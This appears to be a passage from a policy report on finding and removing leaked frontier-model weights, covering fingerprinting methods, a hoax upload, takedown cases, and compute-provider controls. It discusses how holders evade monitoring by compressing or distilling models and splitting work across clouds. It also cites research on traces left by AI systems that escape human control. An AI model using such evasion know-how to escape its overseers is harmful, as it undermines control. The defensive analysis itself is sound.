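Monitors who find a suspect server usually can't read its model's weights, but they may be able to ask the model questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to identify it. Correct answers are less useful because capable models tend to share them. The method starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and selects 40 that the original model answers wrongly, choosing the same option with confidence however the options are ordered. It also checks that an unrelated model rarely makes the same choice. In one example, a closely related model repeated 39 of the original's 40 choices, while an unrelated model repeated 10.

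Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Four older methods detected between 7% and 19% at the same threshold. One of them, Model Provenance Testing, did much better when Li and colleagues tried it, finding 146 of 160 derivatives with one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons.

The difference probably comes largely from how the testers prompted the models. Zhang and colleagues prompted some original models with plain text but the suspect models through chat formats, which changes how models respond. When they used plain text throughout, the best older method detected 81.6%. Monitors can't choose the format a stranger's server uses, so the harder test, with mixed formats, is probably closer to a real investigation.

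When leaked copies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the test has low error rates. Suppose monitors test all 10,600 servers in the Censys count and exactly one runs the leaked weights. With Stemma's error rates, they would have an 88% chance of flagging the right server but should also expect about 106 false alarms, so any given alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being correct. With the error rates that Li and colleagues found, they should expect four or five false alarms, and any given alarm would have about a 17% chance of being correct. Police could use either set of alarms as a shortlist, but an alarm alone would not justify a raid.

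Other methods handle long lists of suspect models or suspects that nobody can query. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) controls the error over a whole list of candidates. With two true relatives among 50 models, its shortlists averaged 2.1 models and achieved 96% coverage. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) needs only text, such as the posts of a suspected bot. A model's later training examples partly overwrite the influence of earlier ones, so its text can carry a trace of the order in which it saw them. The developer knows this order and can test the text for it. Because the order was random, text from an unrelated source should show no trace of it, which lets the method limit false alarms to a chosen rate.

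A behavioural match doesn't prove a leak. Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as relatives, so a strong match could come from stolen weights or from an imitation trained on the original's answers. They also did not test Stemma against people who change a model to avoid detection. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' likely next words on 250 questions, avoids claiming exact provenance because outputs can't reliably establish it. Monitors eventually need the file or a witness to establish that weights leaked.

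### A model swapped without a drop in scores

Ordinary quality checks can miss a change of model. The company Prime Intellect runs open models for customers. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an intruder replaced the DeepSeek model behind one of these services with a publicly available derivative that someone had altered to remove its refusals. The derivative answered customers for about 53 hours.

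When the company later tested the substitute, its scores were unaffected on a benchmark of difficult science questions and another of tool-use tasks, but it had almost stopped refusing harmful requests. On three sets of such requests, refusals fell from 98 of 100 to 1, from 304 of 313 to 2, and from 198 of 240 to none.

A short routine test would have exposed the change. Assuming the requests are independent, a model that refuses 98% of such requests has about a three-in-a-billion chance of answering five in a row, while the altered model would answer all five about 95% of the time. Measuring only capability would have given a monitor no reason to investigate further.

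These were open weights, so the incident was not a leak, but someone holding leaked weights would probably want to make the same alteration. Refusal tests can't identify an altered copy, because many unrelated models also answer harmful requests. Prime Intellect could reconstruct what the intruder had done from its machines' disks, memory and process records. But it keeps no logs of customers' requests, and a provider with the same policy would have no log showing what customers had asked a leaked model.

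### The numbat upload

A false alarm could lead responders to treat a closed circle, or no leak at all, as a breakout. In November 2026, an anonymous user, burner22, uploaded *numbat* to Hugging Face, claiming it was a checkpoint (a snapshot saved during training) of an unreleased Anthropic model in the same class as Claude Mythos. The description said the model had about 14 trillion weights, in 772 files totalling 7.72 terabytes. Hugging Face displayed a size of 6.8 trillion weights and 5,846 downloads in the past month.

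The two sizes may be compatible. According to the description, each weight takes up about four bits, so two fit in a byte. If the site counts each byte as one weight, it will display roughly half the true number.

Agreement of this kind is weak evidence because sizes are easy to fake. *leviathan 19t*, another upload to the site, is listed at 19 trillion weights and 9.5 terabytes but contains only zeros, and its maker transferred only a few hundred kilobytes to create it. *vacuum 16t* is a similar upload listed at 16.5 trillion weights. The download count doesn't show how many people have the file either, because the site's counter generally registers requests for a small file rather than finished transfers of a whole model. If all 5,846 downloads had been complete, the site would have sent out about 45 petabytes.

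The uploader's other evidence is no stronger. burner22 wrote that the name "numbat" appears in source code that leaked in March from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but if so, anyone who had read the code could have borrowed the name. The description emphasizes that the number formats are consistent across all the files, but a program could fill files with random numbers in consistent formats. It also gives unfinished training as a reason the model might perform badly. Few people could run the model to check, because the weights alone would fill about 85 of Amazon's AI chips by burner22's estimate.

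All this fits a hoax at least as well as a leak, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Anthropic could probably find out quickly by comparing one of the files with its own checkpoints. It has some reason not to publish the answer, because if it denied every false leak, people would suspect that any leak it didn't deny was real.

Others who investigate such an upload should be careful how they open it. burner22 supplied custom code for loading the model, and a fake leak would be a good way to spread malware. One of the malicious models in Gigazine's report appeared on 14 November with its malware dormant, and an update activated it 12 days later, so an upload that passes inspection may become unsafe later.

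### What silence proves

Suppose that responders give a 50% chance to the existence of one hidden copy, and that monitors would find such a copy with a 10% chance each month. If the copy exists, the chance that they miss it for 12 months is 0.9^12, or about 28%. If it doesn't exist, they are certain to find nothing, assuming no false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it exists after a silent year is

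(0.5 × 0.28) / (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5) ≈ 22%

The silence is evidence against a leaked copy, but there is still more than a one-in-five chance that one exists. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 28 months of silence.

The result depends heavily on how good the monitoring is. If monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting a hidden copy each month, a year without a detection lowers the probability that one exists only from 50% to 44%. If the monthly chance is 30%, the probability falls to about 1.4%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Responders who began 90% sure of a hidden copy should still be about 72% sure after a year without a detection if the monthly chance is 10%.

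Assuming a constant monthly chance of detection also overstates what monitoring can show if some holders can never be detected. Suppose that, if a hidden copy exists, there is an even chance that it is on a disconnected machine where monitors will never find it, and that otherwise they have the usual 10% chance of finding it each month. After a year without a detection, the probability that the copy exists is 39%, not 22%. That probability never falls below a third, however long monitoring continues, because the same monitoring can't rule out a copy on a disconnected machine.

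Nobody seems to have measured the detection rate for leaked frontier weights. Monitors could estimate it roughly by hiding harmless test files where leaked copies might appear and recording how many their searches find. This would measure their coverage of websites and open servers fairly well, but hardly measure their coverage of private machines.

### Estimating the copies nobody has seen

Once there are several sightings, two monitors can estimate a total by comparing their lists. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one monitor finds 40 copies, another finds 30, and 12 copies are on both lists. The second monitor has found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all copies, its own 30 sightings imply a total of 100. In general,

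estimated total = (first count × second count) / overlap

which here is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The monitors have seen 58 different copies between them, so about 42 remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130.

The most important assumption is that the monitors search independently. If the first monitor tells the second about eight copies that the second would otherwise have missed, the second list grows to 38 and the overlap to 20. The estimate then falls to 76, although the number of copies hasn't changed. SentinelLABS and Censys worked together, so they could not provide two independent counts. Dividing the search between monitors causes the opposite error. If one watches American sites and the other Chinese ones, the overlap may be only 4, and the estimate rises to 300.

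Mistakes in matching copies also shift the result. If changed internet addresses hide three of the 12 overlaps, the estimate rises from 100 to 133.

The larger problem is again private use. If there are 100 copies on open servers and another 200 on disconnected machines, two monitors who search only open servers will estimate a total of about 100, even if they work independently and make no mistakes. Their estimate covers only the copies that at least one of them had some chance of finding, so responders should treat it as a lower bound on the total unless they have reason to think it is too high.

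### Who has to report a leak

A duty to report can reveal leaks that developers know about but scans would miss. The duties in force in late 2026 cover leaked weights unevenly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt appears to have no duty to report it.

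New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and directs reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the version the legislature first passed, a theft of weights could be reportable even if it injured no one, as long as it clearly raised the risk of serious harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's wording, so, like California's law, it probably doesn't require companies to report thefts that injure no one.

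The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the accompanying code of practice as voluntary guidance on how to comply with the act. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, and to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. The recent postponement of parts of the act to 2027 and 2028, which the paper also mentions, applies to high-risk AI systems rather than to these duties.

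| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers a theft that has injured nobody? | Report goes to | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Apparently not | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Probably not | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to developers that signed it | Yes | EU AI Office | 5 days |

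These deadlines are short enough for a closed-circle leak in which copies double every 60 days. If copies of a public download double every 12 hours, they can double six times in 72 hours, ten times in five days and thirty times in 15 days, so a report made at the deadline would mostly describe spread that had already happened.

A report to one government may not reach the people who could act on it. California exempts these reports from its public-records law. This protects the developer's security, but hosting sites and other developers may never hear of the leak. All three rules apply to developers, so they don't require a report from a hosting site that finds a leaked model or a cloud company that suspects a customer of running one. The deadlines start only when the developer finds out, so the rules don't help detect a theft that the developer has missed.

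## Removing copies from websites and file-sharing networks

When monitors find leaked weights on a public website, the developer's quickest option is usually to ask the site to delete them. This takes only a short letter and doesn't require going to a court or the police. Takedown requests work well when the host is a company that wants to stay within the law, but poorly when the files are spread across a network of strangers' computers.

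### How a takedown works

Most takedowns follow the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. It protects a site from liability for its users' copyright infringements if the site promptly removes the material when the copyright owner complains.

The act doesn't require the site to search for copies, so the owner has to find the copy and then send a notice. One notice that Meta sent to GitHub over its language model, Llama, was about a page long (Meta, 2023). In it, Meta's agent named the model, gave the address of the repository (a project's folder of files), stated a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised, and swore under penalty of perjury to be acting for the owner.

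The host then has little discretion over whether to comply. According to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice*, GitHub mostly checks whether a notice meets the act's minimum requirements and doesn't act as a judge. Its main choice concerns forks, the linked copies of a repository that other users make. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised to leave forks alone unless a notice explicitly included them. But if the original and its forks number more than 100 repositories, and the sender alleges that most forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub disables them all. Meta's notice gave one address, and GitHub took down 403 repositories. In 2025, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each, according to GitHub totals cited by Jenkins (2026) in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

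A user who objects to a takedown notice can send a counter-notice. GitHub then restores the content within 10 to 14 days, unless the owner reports that it has gone to court. By law, the user must give a name and address in the counter-notice and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. A hobbyist might do that, but someone who stole the weights almost certainly wouldn't, so a takedown notice against stolen weights would probably stand even if its legal basis were weak.

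After a removal, anyone who saved the file can upload it again under another name or on another site, and the owner has to start over. A host can automatically block exact copies by their hash, but this misses altered copies because their hashes are different.

A takedown notice can also confirm that a leak is real, because the sender claims to own the material and GitHub publishes the notices it acts on. If Anthropic had sent one about the numbat upload, most people would have concluded that the weights were genuine. A developer that doesn't want to confirm a leak could instead ask the host to remove a suspect upload under the host's own rules, for example because it might contain malware.

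### Networks with nobody to serve

BitTorrent has no central host. To share a file, someone publishes a short link containing a hash that identifies it, and other people's software uses the link to find computers that have pieces of the file. Responders can ask a website to delete the link, but anyone can paste it into a chat. Responders can send notices to individual participants or their internet providers, but not to the network as a whole.

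A shared file can be downloaded only while the people still sharing it have all its pieces between them, so Pirate Face, a site that offers open models through file sharing, exaggerates when it advertises links that "can never be taken down". PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only site of the same name that tries to keep models available by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model of which only one copy remains. On 30 November 2026 the site's public catalogue had 33 entries, 23 of them models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. Together the entries came to about 936 gigabytes, less than a single copy of Kimi K3.

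The original repositories for LibreAGI's models were all still on Hugging Face the next day, so the collection is a precaution so far. But people have already organised to preserve models that a host might delete, and they admit new members only by application or invitation. A court could order LibreAGI's operator to close the site, which would remove the catalogue but leave the files on the members' computers.

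### Llama, 2023

Meta made the best-documented attempt to take down the leaked weights of a leading language model. It announced Llama in February 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion weights, and gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The weights were soon available through several BitTorrent links, and one user formally proposed adding one to Meta's own GitHub page.

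Meta began sending takedown requests. According to Vice, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared the text of one and warned users against uploading the weights. A notice dated 20 March, 17 days after the 4chan post, disabled 403 repositories. It targeted llama-dl, a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so disabling it removed a convenient way to get the weights but no copies of them. GitHub restored the script after the user filed a counter-notice arguing that the content didn't qualify for copyright. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* found no sign that Meta had taken further legal action.

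By then others had built on Llama. Within ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, which ran compressed versions of Llama on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest Llama that cost less than $600 to make. The developers of Vicuna, another derivative, published only the differences between its weights and Llama's, to respect Meta's licence. Anyone with a leaked copy of Llama could add these differences to its weights to get the full Vicuna model. A takedown of Llama's weights would not have covered llama.cpp, which contained none of them, and arguably would not have covered Vicuna's differences either.

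In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, describing Meta's safeguards as minimal and the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Hawley's office, 2023). They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing the model and how it was changing its policies. Three months after the leak, asking about the next release was probably more useful than demanding that Meta recover the leaked model.

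On 18 July Meta openly released Llama 2, a better model, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. After that there was little point in keeping anyone from obtaining the first Llama, so containment had lasted four and a half months at most. Nobody knows how many more people would have obtained Llama without the notices, but it was probably not many, since the torrents were available first and the notices could not remove them.

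### Claude Code, 2026

The Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026 is a recent and well-recorded test of takedowns, although it involved source code rather than weights. Claude Code is a programming tool whose model runs on Anthropic's servers. A program on the user's computer, called the harness, gives the model its tools and instructions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that the leak exposed the harness but not the weights.

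Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 of the tool to npm, a public registry from which developers install software. The package included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a debugging file that links the compact code computers run to the readable code programmers write. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that the company's build tool makes these maps by default and that nobody had listed them among the files to exclude. Anyone with the map could recover about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The security researcher Chaofan Shou quickly noticed it, and copies spread across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the package and blamed human error. It had made a similar mistake in February 2025, and the next month GitHub applied a notice from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories.

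This time the company sent GitHub a notice listing a repository with the leaked code and 96 of its forks. Because the company also alleged that most of the forks infringed as much as the original, GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some of these were forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository and contained no leaked code, so the removal burdened developers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said this was unintentional, and one of its engineers blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Within hours the company had narrowed its request to the one repository and 96 forks it had listed. Jenkins and Heise's *Claude Code Leak* refers to 8,100 notices or requests, but that is the number of repositories GitHub disabled under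 one notice.

The takedown made exact copies harder to find. But Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, had already used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of the leaked code from TypeScript into Python. Jin published the result overnight as Claw-Code. According to Jenkins, it collected 100,000 bookmarks, became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history, and was still online a month later. It is unclear whether Claw-Code infringes Anthropic's copyright, because no court has compared the two programs.

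Criminals exploited the leak without needing a copy of the code. Within 24 hours they were offering malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets as "leaked Claude Code", from GitHub pages that appeared near the top of Google's results. Trend Micro found 104 repositories created within a week of the leak that had related keywords, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. The group behind the malware had been running similar scams since February under more than 25 brand names, and opened another account whenever GitHub removed a page. For example, GitHub took down the account idbzoomh, and Trend Micro also lists an account called idbzoomh1.

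Copies of leaked weights are probably easier to remove than this case suggests. A programmer or an AI model can read source code and write a different program that does the same job, but nobody can rewrite weights this way. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which requires training a new model. A 60-megabyte source map is also much easier to share than a terabyte of weights.

### Copyright, trade secrets and a host's own rules

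A developer doesn't have to prove that copyright protects its weights to have them removed, but the question matters if a user sends a counter-notice and the developer has to sue. No American court appears to have answered it. US copyright protects original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Weights raise a similar problem because an automated procedure, rather than a person, sets each number. The expense of training doesn't solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that effort without creativity does not qualify for copyright.

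A developer could reply that its staff chose the training data, designed the architecture and adjusted the training until they liked the result. It could also point out that copyright covers the machine-readable version of a program, even though software generates that version automatically. But that version is a translation of code a person wrote, whereas weights don't translate any human-written text. Copyright in weights therefore looks harder to claim than copyright in code, and even the claim to code is becoming doubtful as AI writes more of it. According to one report that Jenkins cites, Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code.

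If a developer sued and lost, its later notices would be much less persuasive. That may be one reason Meta stopped pursuing llama-dl, although the company hasn't said so.

Trade-secret law suits closely guarded weights better than copyright does. It doesn't require a human author, and it protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. However, it has no equivalent of the DMCA notice, so if a host refuses a developer's request to remove the weights, the developer needs a court order. The protection also weakens as more people get the weights.

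*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* shows how this happens. In 1999 a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs appeared on the internet. The association that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner and others who had republished the program, and a California court ordered them to take it down. The state's supreme court ruled in 2003 that such an order need not violate free speech, but sent the case back for a closer look at the trade-secret claim. The following year an appeals court overturned the order because so many people had posted the program by the time it was issued that the association couldn't show there was still a secret to protect. The court added that a secret can survive publication on the internet if the publication is so obscure or brief that the people who would care about the secret don't learn it.

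By this reasoning, a developer has a strong claim in a closed-circle leak, and perhaps also when a host deletes a public upload within hours. After a lasting breakout, the developer would struggle to get a court order against a stranger who merely reposts the file. The thief would still be liable, but suing the thief doesn't remove other people's copies.

A host can also remove a model under its own rules, which avoids both legal questions but depends on the host's willingness to act. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones up. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

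Even a willing host may be slow to remove a prominent file. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes malware posing as an OpenAI model. The repository topped the site's trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The criminals probably inflated the download count.

### Where removed models go

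The closest thing to a measurement of displacement comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, which people had used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The ban mattered because the trade was concentrated on one site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted more than 34,000 downloadable models of this kind, the overwhelming majority of them on Civitai.

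Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models. Using their list, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them, about one in ten, to Hugging Face, where users had reuploaded them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that copies may also remain on users' computers, in private channels and on other platforms, so the total share that survived is probably higher.

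Uploaders gave the models that moved to Hugging Face names such as "Test model", so searching the site for a celebrity's name would not find them. People who knew about a separate website could enter a model's old name, address or hash there and get a link to the new copy. The ban therefore did more to stop curious outsiders than members of the community. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find the copies, but it did not answer when 404 Media asked how it planned to moderate them.

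Civitai also gave its users time to prepare. They began organising an archive when the company first hinted at new rules, and worked faster after it announced a short grace period before the deletions. One user shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. Responders to a leak would do better to remove the copies first and announce the removal afterwards.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found another website set up to archive what Civitai removes. But they argue that making such models harder to get reduces harm even when it can't prevent it. Research on pirated films supports them under some conditions. In *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), Danaher, Smith and Telang studied how British internet users responded when courts ordered providers to block pirate sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went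 to other pirate sites or got around the block. After providers blocked 53 sites at once in November 2014, visits to those sites fell by 90% and the affected users' total piracy fell by 22%, with no increase in visits to unblocked sites. The American film industry helps fund their research centre, but their finding that the first block achieved little did not favour the industry.

Some of those users turned to legal services such as Netflix. People looking for leaked weights could similarly turn to a lawful open model. Takedowns should therefore discourage most people when a decent open model is available, but not someone who needs an ability that open models lack.

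### Removing a large file in time

The weights of a frontier model take so long to download that a fast takedown can interrupt people before they finish. Suppose a host removes uploads after six hours on average, with the same chance of removal in every hour. An upload then lasts at least t hours with probability e^(−t/6). The table shows the chance that someone who starts downloading as soon as the file appears, at 100 megabits per second, finishes before it is removed.

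| File | Size | Download time | Chance that the upload lasts that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code source map | 59.8 MB | 5 seconds | More than 99.9% |
| Smallest Llama of 2023 | About 13 GB | 17 minutes | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | About 1.4 TB | 31 hours | 0.6% |

A six-hour takedown would thus have been useless against the source map and nearly useless against the smallest Llama, but would stop almost everyone with this connection from getting a model the size of Kimi K3. The estimate is optimistic in some ways, because people can resume an interrupted download if the same file appears elsewhere, and someone may upload a compressed version. On a connection ten times faster, the chance of finishing rises from 0.6% to 60%, and a single person who finishes can start a torrent.

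A new torrent is also vulnerable at first. If its creator has the only complete copy of a 1.4-terabyte file and can upload at 100 megabits per second, sending every piece out once takes at least 31 hours. If the creator's internet provider or the police disconnect the machine before then, the downloaders have an incomplete file and nobody to get the rest from. From a rented server with a gigabit connection, the same upload takes about three hours, so responders would need to have contacts at hosting companies before the leak. Meta sent its notice about llama-dl 17 days after the leak, which would have been far too late in either case.

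Once several people have a complete copy and are willing to share it, deleting web pages mainly stops casual searchers from finding the weights. For more determined people, the main remaining obstacle is getting the hardware needed to run the model.

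## Cutting off the servers that run leaked copies

A holder can keep a terabyte of leaked weights on a drive for years without anyone noticing, but running the model requires expensive machines that often belong to somebody else. Responders who can't find the file may therefore still be able to stop people from running it, or at least from running it on a large scale. This works better the more hardware the model needs, and holders can reduce that requirement a good deal.

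### How much hardware a leaked model needs

A chip can run a model quickly only if the weights are in fast memory, so the size of the file sets the minimum number of chips:

chips needed = number of weights × bytes per weight × 1.2 / memory per chip

The factor of 1.2 is a rough allowance for the working memory a model uses while it answers. Long conversations or many simultaneous users need more. The table starts from a model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte (8 bits).

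| Version | File size | Chips with 80 GB | Chips with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 15 | 5 |
| Compressed to 4 bits | 500 GB | 8 | 3 |
| Compressed to 2 bits | 250 GB | 4 | 2 |
| Distilled to 70 billion weights, 4 bits | 35 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums. For Kimi K3, which needs at least eight of Nvidia's 288-gigabyte GB300 chips, the formula gives six.

Compressing a model from 8 bits per weight to 4 usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, while going down to 2 reduces it more. If the developer already stores its weights at about 4 bits, as Moonshot does, someone with a leaked copy gains less by compressing it. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the leaked model's outputs, saves the most hardware but loses more of the model's ability. The holder needs large servers only long enough to generate the training examples, and can then run the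 smaller model on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

A patient holder may not need AI chips. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If a one-terabyte model uses 5%, the machine has to read 50 gigabytes per token. Ordinary server memory can deliver around 500 gigabytes a second, so the model could produce up to ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. That would be enough for someone with a few questions about a pathogen. A criminal group that wanted a thousand copies attacking companies at the same speed would need 10,000 tokens a second, which would take many AI chips. Cutting off hardware therefore limits how much holders can do with the weights more than it stops them from using the weights at all.

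In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to monitoring or restricting AI work at the data-centre level. They give their lowest rating for technical readiness to doing the same for consumer computers, which can run compressed and distilled models.

### What a compute provider would need to know

People with leaked copies who want to run a large model at scale will often rent chips. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost about $35,000 a month, far less than the price of buying them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections* that most large-scale AI use already takes place on clusters that cloud companies own.

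The paper by O'Brien and colleagues is mainly about models that the developer still controls. They concede that restricting or withdrawing a model fails once someone has stolen the weights, and in an appendix they propose a role for compute providers. Providers would record how much computing each customer uses, check the identity of large customers and keep a direct line to law enforcement. After an incident, they would work out who rented the machines and whose model was running, then shut it down. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to closing the servers behind an illegal drug market, which stops the site even if nobody knows who runs it.

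A provider can easily shut down a machine it owns, but it first has to know which one is running the leaked model. Customer checks may not reveal much, because a leaked model needs so few chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest checking, for example, a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months, or about 2.2 million chip-hours. Someone who runs a leaked model on sixteen chips for the same period uses 1.6% of that. A threshold low enough to catch this person would also catch many start-ups and university laboratories.

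Customers can also split their work among several cloud companies. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) considers developers who do this with a training run to stay under a reporting threshold. Inference (running a finished model) is easier to split because each copy works by itself.

Workload records, such as the power a chip draws, can show providers what sort of work a customer is doing. Training uses extra energy because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that produces an answer. But a leaked model answering questions shows no such difference from a lawful model of similar design. If the developer told providers the leaked model's size and number of layers, they could probably use memory and timing records to draw up a shortlist of possible copies. They would then have to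 test the weights or question the model, and either would mean looking inside a customer's machine.

Payment records may provide other leads. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, lists unusual cloud bills and cryptocurrency payments among the traces they could leave. It rates infrastructure traces as the most promising evidence for anyone with access to the right data. But competing companies hold those data, and a company that finds nothing suspicious in its own records can't rule out a copy at another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that inference monitoring has to cover every running copy. It therefore favours keeping weights in a few very secure places from the start, which is no longer possible after a leak.

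### What privacy rules allow

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer storage or computing to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' files. They may do so in some cases, for example if the customer consents or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and police can get the contents with a warrant. A provider may give usage and billing records to a private party, such as the developer, but usually needs a legal demand, consent or an emergency to give them to the government.

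The act restricts disclosure more than inspection. A provider can probably examine its own machines, unless it has promised customers not to, and close an account that breaks its terms.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store. But a host that learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. Data-protection law also limits what providers may do with information about individual customers. It is much easier for a provider to act on a specific tip than to search every customer's machines, so responders need some other evidence of where to look.

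### What has changed since 2023

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks might have helped trace a foreign holder of leaked weights, but the reporting requirement probably would not have, because someone with stolen weights has no need to train a large model. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

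Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Security Priorities* that existing incident-response plans still largely leave out model theft, and that there is no clear way to detect it, attribute it or remedy it. They recommend simulated-theft exercises and written playbooks for each company involved. Some of them work for companies that sell AI security services, so they would benefit if others took this advice.

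Cloud companies have adopted confidential computing, which could make leaked models harder to find. The customer's program runs in a sealed part of the processor, and even the cloud company's administrators can't read what is inside. AI developers want this because it protects their weights from theft, but a thief who rented such a machine would get the same protection.

The sealed area can produce a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a process called attestation. A provider could in principle require that statement to cover the weights and refuse any that are on a list of leaked files. But a copy with slightly changed weights would no longer match the list, so the provider would need a list of approved models instead. Every customer who fine-tunes a model would then have to ask for permission to run it.

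### The campaign against cracked Cobalt Strike

The best-measured comparison is with Cobalt Strike, a program that security professionals use to simulate attacks. They plant a small program on a target's computer and control it from a server. Criminals do the same with cracked copies, older versions altered to run without a licence. The owner can't recall these copies, just as a developer can't recall leaked weights, so responders have targeted the servers that run them.

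The harm was large enough to justify a long campaign. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, criminals used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years. One such attack, in 2021, took over more than 80% of the computer system of Ireland's health service.

In March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra, and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, to pursue the servers. The order let them notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, which helped take the servers offline, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

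Britain's National Crime Agency led a parallel three-year investigation, Operation Morpheus, which ended in July 2024. The investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 (86%). To coordinate the work, Europol, the EU's police agency, organised more than 40 meetings between police forces and private partners, according to Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*.

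In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and the average time between detecting a server and taking it down had fallen to under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra keeps sending notices until a copy is gone, then watches in case it reappears.

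### What independent counts show

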